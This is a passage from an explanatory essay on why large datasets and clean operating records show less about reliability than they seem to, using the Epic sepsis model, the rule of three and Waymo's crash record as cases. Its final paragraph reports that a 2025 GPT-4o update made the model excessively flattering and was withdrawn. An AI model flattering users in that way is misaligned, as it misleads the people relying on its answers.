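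*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem that remains even when the training data suits the job. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source, and it then returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. The researchers retrained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only details such as the random seed. The retrained models scored alike on ordinary held-out tests but differed on stress tests, which check a particular behaviour that matters in practice.

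A medication checker could learn to compare each dose with the patient's kidney function, or it could instead learn that dosing errors are common in prescriptions from the kidney ward. If the training hospital keeps all its kidney patients on that ward, both versions may score equally well. At a hospital that spreads those patients across wards, the version that relies on the ward will miss errors. Another million records from the training hospital would not show which version the checker had learned, but a few hundred from the other hospital might.

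Underspecification is a direct problem for using the amount of training data as a proxy for reliability. The retrained models learned from exactly the same data, so the amount of data cannot explain why one is more reliable than another.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the misleading clue does improve the test score. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because those marks reflected the doctors' judgement, a model that used them would score better in testing, but the marks would be missing when it had to help make the diagnosis. If every batch of data contained the ink, collecting more would strengthen the model's reliance on it.

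### What a large but skewed sample is worth

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a result in 2018 that puts a number on the value of a large, unrepresentative dataset. It concerns the use of a sample to estimate an average for a whole population. The error in the estimate is exactly

ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

where f is the fraction of the population in the sample and σ is the standard deviation, or spread, of the quantity across the population. The important term is ρ, the correlation between that quantity and whether a record got into the sample. In a random sample ρ is close to zero and varies by chance. When something about the way people collect the data favours certain records, ρ settles at some other value.

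A random sample of m records has a typical error of about σ/√m. Setting the two errors equal gives the size of the random sample that would do as well as the skewed one:

m ≈ (f/(1−f))/ρ²

Suppose the vendor's 3 million records come from the 60 million held by all the hospitals that might buy the product, so f is 0.05, and suppose ρ is 0.005. By the formula, the 3 million records are about as useful for estimating an average as 2,100 records chosen at random.

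Even a correlation of 0.005 can make an estimate misleading. Suppose 5% of all records contain a medication error. The correlation would be 0.005 if a record with an error had a 5.5% chance of reaching the vendor and any other record had a 5.0% chance, perhaps because hospitals with more errors were slightly more willing to share their data. The vendor would then estimate that about 5.5% of records contain errors. The usual formula for a sample of 3 million gives a margin of error of about 0.03 percentage points, so the vendor would be very confident in a figure that was wrong by half a point. Meng's example was polling for the 2016 US presidential election, where a correlation of similar size would make 2.3 million responses only as informative as about 400 random ones.

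Meng's result applies directly to data used for measurement, such as a test set or a survey of how often errors occur. It applies to training data only by analogy, because a model can learn which drugs interact from a skewed set of patients if the set has enough examples of each interaction, and developers can give under-represented cases extra weight. The analogy is still useful because collecting more records in the same way does not remove a bias in how they are collected.

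### The Epic sepsis model

A widely used model for predicting sepsis had many of these problems. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records for a large share of US hospitals, released the model in 2018 to regularly score each patient's risk. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. By the time of the first independent test, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

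Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published that test in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined the model's scores from 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. Random guessing would get 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63.

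At the alert threshold Michigan used, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%). About one in eight of those patients had sepsis. The model missed 1,709 (67%) of the patients with sepsis, but it flagged 183 who had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had set a low threshold that would suit a rapid response team screening many patients. It said a higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also said the model might have helped the 183 patients in real time. That point is fair, since a warning is most valuable when doctors have missed something. The point about the threshold is weaker, because the model would have missed even more cases at a higher threshold, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

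Epic and the researchers also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. If they were right, adding another 405,000 encounters with the same codes might not have corrected the problem.

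The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients at the same hospital. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was partly relying on the doctors' own suspicions, as reflected in the tests and treatments they ordered, much as the skin cancer classifier relied on the ink.

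Results elsewhere varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies with more than 900,000 patients and reported an AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. But Epic's index for predicting patient deterioration scored 0.79 in outside studies, almost the same as the 0.80 pooled from the company's own sites, so the review doesn't support a general distrust of vendors' numbers.

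Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. This version uses a different type of model, addresses some of the earlier criticisms and can be retrained on a hospital's own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had adapted the model to their own patients. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site. It still performed well when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

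The new version still needs checking at each site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, so a threshold copied from a neighbouring hospital could perform badly. At these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. The study may also somewhat overstate the model's performance, because its definition of sepsis depended on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, and the model's live alerts could have prompted those orders. Wong and colleagues found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

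Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, retrained the second version on about 250,000 local encounters at Mass General Brigham. They then ran it silently on 198,494 later encounters, so its scores could not influence care. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. For the definition used in training, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first order for a lactic acid test, a common early step when doctors suspect sepsis.

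The version retrained on 250,000 encounters performed better than the first version, which was trained on 405,000. A reviewer who compared only the amounts of training data would therefore have chosen the wrong one. The newer version had several advantages besides local data, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the change in data. Wong and colleagues suggest causes for the first version's poor results, including its use of antibiotics as a predictor, its outcome labels and its limited ability to generalize, but they do not include a shortage of data. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version.

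### When scale is a reason for more scrutiny

Regulators of general-purpose AI treat the scale of training as a sign of risk, whereas vendors present it as evidence of reliability. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Unless the developer rebuts this presumption, it must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

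The thresholds in these laws are for computation, which depends heavily on the amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly a seventeenth of the EU threshold. A model of the same size would cross the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

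Legislators use scale here as a sign of capability, and of how much damage a model could do if it failed or someone misused it. This is compatible with the finding that more data lowers average error. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes on any given task, but people will trust it with harder and riskier ones, and larger models are not always more consistent. The threshold is a rough measure even of capability, since Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same amount of computation. It is a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, but it can't replace the examination.

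### What to ask about the data

Saria and Subbaswamy recommend "datasheets", standard documents that describe how a dataset was made and what it is for. The hospital could ask for one, and should make sure that it answers these questions:

- **How many different patients do the 3 million records cover, and where and when did the vendor get them?** The answer reveals repetition, and lets the hospital compare those patients with its own. The vendor should also confirm that no patient appears in both the training data and the test.
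- **Who decided which prescriptions were errors?** If pharmacists did, the hospital should ask how often a second pharmacist disagreed. If the labels came from billing or incident reports, they will leave out errors that nobody noticed.
- **Would the system have all the same information at the moment it has to give a warning?** A record that includes a pharmacist's later correction gives away the answer.
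- **How many examples are there of each error that could seriously harm a patient?** A total for all errors would mostly reflect the common, minor ones.
- **What happens when the vendor retrains the model with a different random seed?** If the retrained versions disagree about the hospital's own patients, the data has not settled what the model should do for them.

The hospital could also have its pharmacists check the system's output on 2,100 of the hospital's own records, chosen at random. That would give a good estimate of how often the system makes mistakes of any kind, but testing it against the hospital's limit on serious errors would take far more cases, 30,000 by the figures in IEC 61508.

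## How much trouble-free operation shows about the failure rate

The 30,000 cases that IEC 61508 would require of the hospital's vendor come from a short calculation. Reviewers can use the same calculation to turn any failure-free record into an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit is often higher than people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each case with probability p, and that the cases are independent, so a failure on one doesn't change the chance of failure on another. The chance of no failure is 1 − p for one case and (1 − p)^n for n cases. A medication checker that averages one serious error per 10,000 cases, the highest rate the hypothetical hospital will tolerate, has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 cases without a serious error. At twice that error rate the chance is 14%, and at three times the rate it is 5%.

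A 95% confidence bound is the failure rate at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time. To find it, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the required number of cases is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, ln(0.01) is about −4.6, so the required number is about 4.6/p.

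| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed at 95% confidence | Clean cases needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

The pilot's 10,000 cases had no serious errors, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is at most 3 in 10,000. That upper bound is three times the hospital's limit, and it holds only if the pilot resembled the hospital's own future use.

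A clean record means only that nobody noticed a failure. If the pilot's staff would have caught half of the serious errors, 10,000 cases with none reported support an upper bound of 6 in 10,000 on the serious error rate. Monthly renewals of the same prescriptions would also weaken the record, because they are not independent trials.

A single failure considerably raises the number of cases needed. The chance of at most one failure in n cases is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1), and setting that to 5% gives about 4.74/p cases. One serious error in the pilot would have raised the bound from 3 to 4.7 in 10,000, two errors would have raised it to 6.3, and three to 7.8. A test that allowed one error would have needed about 47,400 cases to satisfy the hospital. The vendor should choose the plan before testing starts, because repeatedly extending a test until the results meet the standard gives a bad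 product more than a 5% chance of passing.

Good systems also often fail a clean-run test, so a failure is weak evidence that a system is unacceptable. A checker that averages one serious error in 20,000 cases is twice as reliable as the hospital requires, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without one. Even a checker ten times better than required would fail about a quarter of the time.

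### What to expect next

A confidence bound doesn't tell the hospital how likely the checker is to make a serious error in the coming year. To answer that, reviewers need a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out the case of an observer who starts in complete ignorance. If the system has run for t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without one is

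t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The formula follows from treating every possible failure rate λ as equally likely before the test. A system with failure rate λ has probability e^(−λt₀) of surviving a test of t₀ hours, so after a failure-free test the observer weights each rate in proportion to that probability. The formula is the weighted average of e^(−λt), the probability of surviving another t hours.

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so after 1,000 clean hours, an observer with no other information should expect an even chance of another 1,000. The same reasoning works for cases. If the invented hospital handles 10,000 cases a month, then based on the pilot it has a 50% chance of a clean first month and about an 8% chance of a clean first year.

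Those odds may seem too pessimistic for reviewers who already know something about a product, as most do. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can argue over how to represent ignorance, but they say no such argument can close a gap of several factors of ten between the reliability someone needs and the reliability a feasible test can show. Strong prior evidence can help, but it needs its own justification. An observer who will test for only a thousand hours and wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours must more or less believe from the start that the product can run that long.

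### Why testing can't demonstrate the highest reliability

Aviation authorities limit each catastrophic failure condition to one occurrence per billion flight hours, a rate far too low for anyone to verify by testing. By the formula above, an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate would need to see a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of seeing a billion more.

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, or one failure every 10 billion hours on average. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

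Some systems can be tested faster than they are used. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could reach the same target in about 1.3 years if a system receives one input a day in use and they can try a new input every tenth of a second. This doesn't help with a flight control system because it already handles ten or more inputs a second. The hospital's checker could process 30,000 stored cases overnight, but pharmacists would also have to decide whether each answer was right, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes a case.

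Another possible approach is to keep finding and fixing faults, then use the improving trend to predict the reliability of the final version. Littlewood and Strigini show that the gains shrink quickly, using test data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

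Faults differ in how often they cause failures. Testers tend to find the frequent ones first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only once in about 5,000 years of running. Testing a single copy is unlikely to reveal such a fault, but 5,000 copies in constant use would together produce the error about once a year.

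Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one experimental program, in which the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. The extrapolation is also valid only if repairs work. A bad repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the new version for a long time.

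Software can be extremely reliable even if nobody can demonstrate this before it goes into use. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but people knew this from the switches' service record. The argument about what anyone can demonstrate beforehand applies to any system whose users need failures to be that rare, whether it runs on hand-written rules or a trained model.

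### 275 million miles

Driverless cars are the best-known application of the rule of three. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. With p = 0.0000000109, the number of miles needed without a death is

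ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 275 million

A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance, assuming no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 deaths at the human rate. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release, and would need other methods as well.

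When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That total is within 2% of the RAND figure but does not meet the RAND test, because people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars.

### Which fatal crashes involved Waymo's cars

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)'s *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies that run driverless cars to report any fatal crash in which the automation was on in the 30 seconds before the crash. Waymo's reports to the agency describe at least two fatal crashes involving its driverless cars up to June 2026.

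The earlier crash happened in San Francisco in January 2025. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-9724*, Waymo states that an empty Waymo had stopped in a line of traffic when an SUV approaching at extreme speed hit the car behind the Waymo and pushed that car into it. The crash involved at least six vehicles, and someone in one of them died.

The other crash was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Report 30270-11713*, an empty Waymo was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner. The rider fell into the road, where another car struck him and drove away. He died in hospital.

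The 271.3 million miles do not include a later death. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Waymo wrote the two reports, and a report to NHTSA does not establish who was at fault. According to Waymo, other drivers initiated both crashes. Leaving these crashes out of a comparison with human drivers would still be unfair, because the human figures also include people whose cars were hit from behind. A reviewer could count only the crashes that Waymo's cars caused, but would then need a human rate that counts only the crashes those drivers caused.

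A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, provides a closer human comparison than RAND's figure. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers the urban areas and years in which Waymo was operating, and its count excludes interstates and freeways. It found 4,895 cases of a human driver being in a fatal crash over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. That is about twice RAND's rate, partly because the study counts every vehicle in a crash. The San Francisco crash, with one death, would add one to RAND's total but at least six to this one.

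At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes, on average, over 271.3 million miles. The chance of two or fewer would be about 6%, which is suggestive but just short of the usual 95% standard. One more fatal crash in the records would raise the chance to 15%. The human rate is also only roughly comparable, since it includes faster roads and was measured mostly before Waymo drove most of its miles.

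The record makes it very unlikely that Waymo's cars are in fatal crashes much more often than human drivers. If their rate were double the human rate, the chance of so few fatal crashes would be below 1 in 1,000. But the record does not yet show that they are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to test fatalities separately. It points instead to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver.

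### Why more common outcomes settle sooner

A fleet needs fewer miles under the rule of three to show that it beats human drivers on a common outcome than on a rare one. The table below applies the rule to the human rates Waymo publishes for injuries and airbag deployments, and to the IIHS rate for fatal crashes. The last two columns compare the number of crashes expected of human drivers over 271.3 million miles with the number in Waymo's record. The injury and airbag figures in these columns are approximate because they come from Waymo's published percentages.

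| Outcome of the crash | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed at 95% confidence | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1,020 | 180 |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 440 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 58 | 3 |
| Death | 0.022 | 136 million | 6 | At least 2 |

The result for serious injuries is far clearer than the one for deaths, although it rests on only three crashes in 271.3 million miles. That count gives an upper bound of about 0.03 crashes per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human rate. The two fatal crashes meet Waymo's definition of this outcome, so they are probably two of the three.

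That count may rise, because Waymo adds a crash only after it has obtained a police report confirming a serious injury or a death. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to the report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Even if the true count were nine, Waymo's rate would be 84% below the human benchmark.

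### How fair the human benchmark is

The more serious doubts are about the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo bases it on police-recorded crashes in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone. For injuries of any severity, it raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably favour the human drivers.

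Even without the correction for unreported injuries, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower. The choice of area makes a bigger difference. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27 for the whole urban area, counting only reported crashes. Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below the first benchmark and about half the second.

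Driverless car companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS read the description of each crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 64 crashes from about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less common.

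The results varied by city and type of crash. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 3% higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles. For crashes with cyclists, the rate was 19% higher, but that was based on just three crashes, and the confidence interval ran from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Dividing a record into smaller groups quickly leaves too few events in each.

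The researchers' judgements were subjective, and they had to rely on mileage figures from Waymo because US companies are not required to publish them. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that this lack of published mileage also prevents anyone from working out how often other companies' driverless cars crash.

Teoh and colleagues raise two further objections that also apply to Waymo's figures. One is that nearly half of the Waymo cars in their 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer because it shows that most of the reduction must come from fewer or milder crashes.

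The other objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Waymo says it cannot calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A partial substitute is to compare Waymo with recent-model cars driven by humans. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those cars and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars. Newer cars have better safety equipment, but their drivers can still be drunk. The evidence supports the claim that Waymo's cars injure people less often than the traffic around them, but it doesn't show that they drive better than a careful person.

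### When a mild outcome can stand in for a grave one

Injury rates can be established much sooner than death rates, but they may not be a reliable substitute. If Waymo's fatal crashes had fallen by 82%, as its injury crashes did, we would expect about one instead of six. At least two occurred. With about one expected, two or more would occur by chance about 29% of the time, so the record is compatible with deaths falling as much as injuries, but also with a much smaller fall.

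Substituting one outcome for another is reasonable when the same faults cause both and the outcomes differ mainly in severity. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in January 2026. The child had minor injuries, but a similar collision at a higher speed could have been fatal. Minor injuries to pedestrians are therefore a useful warning about pedestrian deaths. It is encouraging that Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected under the human benchmark.

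Other hazards may produce no mild failures before a serious one. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software because, on higher-speed roads, a car that detected a flooded lane might slow down without stopping. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), driving into deep water can cause a loss of control. Nobody could have estimated that risk from years of minor crashes in dry weather.

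A change in the mix of crashes can also change the ratio of deaths to injuries. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than its human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected of human drivers. The usual ratio for human drivers may therefore not apply to Waymo. Waymo's ratio could well be lower, since its cars have no drunk drivers and do not speed, but a reviewer would have to check this separately for each type of crash.

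The mildest outcomes are the hardest to count fairly. Waymo (2025) stopped displaying its comparison of all police-reported crashes because California's police records omit many crashes that only damaged property, though the data can still be downloaded. Outcomes of moderate severity are often the best compromise. Airbag deployments, for example, are common enough to allow a clear comparison within a few million miles, serious enough to matter, and fairly easy to identify in the records for both Waymo and human drivers.

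The hypothetical hospital could also look for minor mistakes that warn of serious ones. If the checker sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms, harmless dosing mistakes would probably show up before a dangerous one. But if it has never learned that two drugs are deadly together, it will miss that pair every time, and there may be no smaller mistakes beforehand.

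## When a past record applies to a new version or a new setting

A clean record gives an upper limit on the failure rate of the system that produced it, under the conditions in which that system ran. Buyers usually want to know about a newer version, or about use somewhere else. Engineers call the argument that connects the two "proven in use". Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. The system handled n cases without a recorded failure.
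2. If it had failed, somebody would have noticed.
3. The cases were independent of one another.
4. The system has not changed since.
5. Future cases will come from the same distribution as the past ones, meaning the same kinds of case in the same proportions.
6. Therefore the failure rate in future use is at most about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

If the five premises are true, the conclusion follows from the rule of three. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, examined the premises because they thought the annex to IEC 61508 gave developers too little help with them. Assessors had told Ladkin that many developers wanted to take the hours from their logs, look up the matching safety integrity level and claim it. Such a claim is generally unjustified because one or more of the premises is false.

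### Whether anyone would have noticed a failure

A log contains only the failures somebody recorded, so Ladkin and Littlewood require that every failure be detected, including those hidden by other failures. If a medication checker misses a dangerous dose while the pharmacy's network is down, staff will record the network fault and may never learn about the dose.

The number of failures on a system's record can depend heavily on who counts them, as Waymo's cars show. In the autumn of 2025 they repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing, which is illegal in every US state. Waymo's report to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), says that no collisions resulted, so a record of crashes would have shown no failures. The same report lists 12 traffic citations, while the Austin school district told CBS News in December that it knew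 of 20 incidents that school year. Cameras may explain some of the difference. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes an Austin bus with cameras that record vehicles passing its extended stop arms.

Waymo's own monitoring also found incidents that outsiders missed, including the earliest known one, which led to no citation. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, asks how many other problems the company has fixed without a recall or a news story. Outsiders cannot tell from public records.

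*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often treat data collected for monitoring or legal compliance as if it were designed to compare systems. Its main example is California's disengagement reports, in which companies testing driverless cars had to state how often the automation disengaged and how far the cars drove. But each company chose its own routes and conditions, and the reports left out private roads and driving in other states. A company could therefore have a low disengagement rate because it tested on easy streets.

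They recommend starting from the claim and checking whether the data fits it. The recorded event has to represent the property of interest, and the count needs a suitable denominator. Reviewers also need to know the conditions of use and who decided what to record. For school bus incidents, the right denominator is the number of encounters with a stopped bus, which Waymo's recall report does not give. Dividing them by total miles would make the problem look very small, because most of those miles involve no school bus.

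Lin and colleagues argue about comparisons between systems and offer no measurements of their own, but a single system's record can fail in the same ways. Operational logs are good evidence when they capture the relevant failure automatically, or when someone checks a random sample of apparently successful cases. A hospital can also plant errors to measure how many its staff report. If they report 80 of 100, the hospital can reasonably assume that they would miss about a fifth of real errors, provided the planted ones are no easier to spot.

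### When more clean tests lower confidence

Computers can now run huge numbers of simulated tests, so a lack of test cases is less of an obstacle than it was. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether the "oracle", the person or program that judges whether each answer is right, can be trusted. A faulty oracle could wrongly pass every test for the same reason, so the results would not be independent, however many there were.

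Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, work out what this kind of doubt does to a reviewer's confidence. Their model has two unknowns: x, the chance that any given test is a failure, and λ, the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in clusters, as they might when a driverless car enters a storm and makes several mistakes in a row. The chance of n clean tests is

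(1 − x) × (1 − x(1 − λ)/(1 − x))^(n − 1)

If the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run of n tests reduces to (1 − x)^n, which shrinks as n grows. When λ is 1, the outcome never changes after the first test, so the chance of a clean run is 1 − x regardless of its length.

As a simplified example, suppose a reviewer is 99% sure that a system fails once in 100,000 cases and that the tests are independent. The reviewer gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the system fails one time in ten but the tests are perfectly correlated, perhaps because they are all easy. After 100,000 clean tests, the reviewer should be about 98% sure of the first explanation. After 500,000, the figure drops to 43%. A system that fails once in 100,000 cases should have failed about five times by then, so a spotless record is suspicious. If the tests are perfectly correlated, a spotless record is equally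 likely after any number of them.

Salako and Zhao reach a similar result with a more general method. The reviewer states a few beliefs, and the method finds the lowest confidence compatible with them. In one of their examples, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the reviewer is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.7 in 100,000. If the reviewer sees a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the bound rises to 1 in 10, about 2,000 times higher. The bound rises this much because 99% confidence allows only 1% doubt, and tests without failures do not reduce the suspicion that the tests are correlated.

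This worst case assumes that the system has at least some faults. If the software might be perfect, a long clean run is no longer surprising. A reviewer who starts out 70% sure that a simple reactor shutdown program has no faults, with the same 0.35% suspicion of correlation, gains confidence with each clean test, up to a limit of about 99.5%. Salako and Zhao do not think anyone can expect driverless-car software to be perfect, because it relies on imperfect machine learning, and the same surely applies to a language model.

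A few isolated failures can help because they show that the tests can produce a failure and that the oracle can detect one, which rules out perfect correlation. If enough clean tests follow, confidence can then rise towards certainty, unless the reviewer initially suspected correlation too strongly. Planted errors provide some of the same reassurance about the oracle, and the reviewer doesn't have to wait for a real failure. A reviewer with a long clean record may learn more from checking the oracle, or from drawing tests from a new source, than from another 100,000 tests of the same kind.

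### Whether an update inherits the old record

Software can fail after a change that looks harmless. Ladkin and Littlewood repeat a story in which someone noticed that the Linux operating system did not clear part of its memory at start-up, and wrote code to clear it. The system had been using the leftover contents to generate random numbers, so after the change the generator and other functions that relied on it stopped working properly.

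Waymo's school-bus failures also came from an update. According to NHTSA's investigation notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's driving system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. On September 22, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta, stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, near students getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a news report and opened its investigation on October 17, judging that other such incidents were likely.

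In its recall report, Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release dated August 20 and deployed widely in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this problem before. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on.

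The 100 million miles were all driven on earlier releases, so they could not reveal a fault that appeared only in August. Waymo requires a new safety determination for an upgrade, and the August release presumably had one. This suggests that such a review can miss an interaction between new code and an old feature.

Language models can change in similarly unexpected ways. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later said that the update had done well in tests before release and that users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve the release measured flattery. Months of experience with the previous version could not have made up for the missing test.

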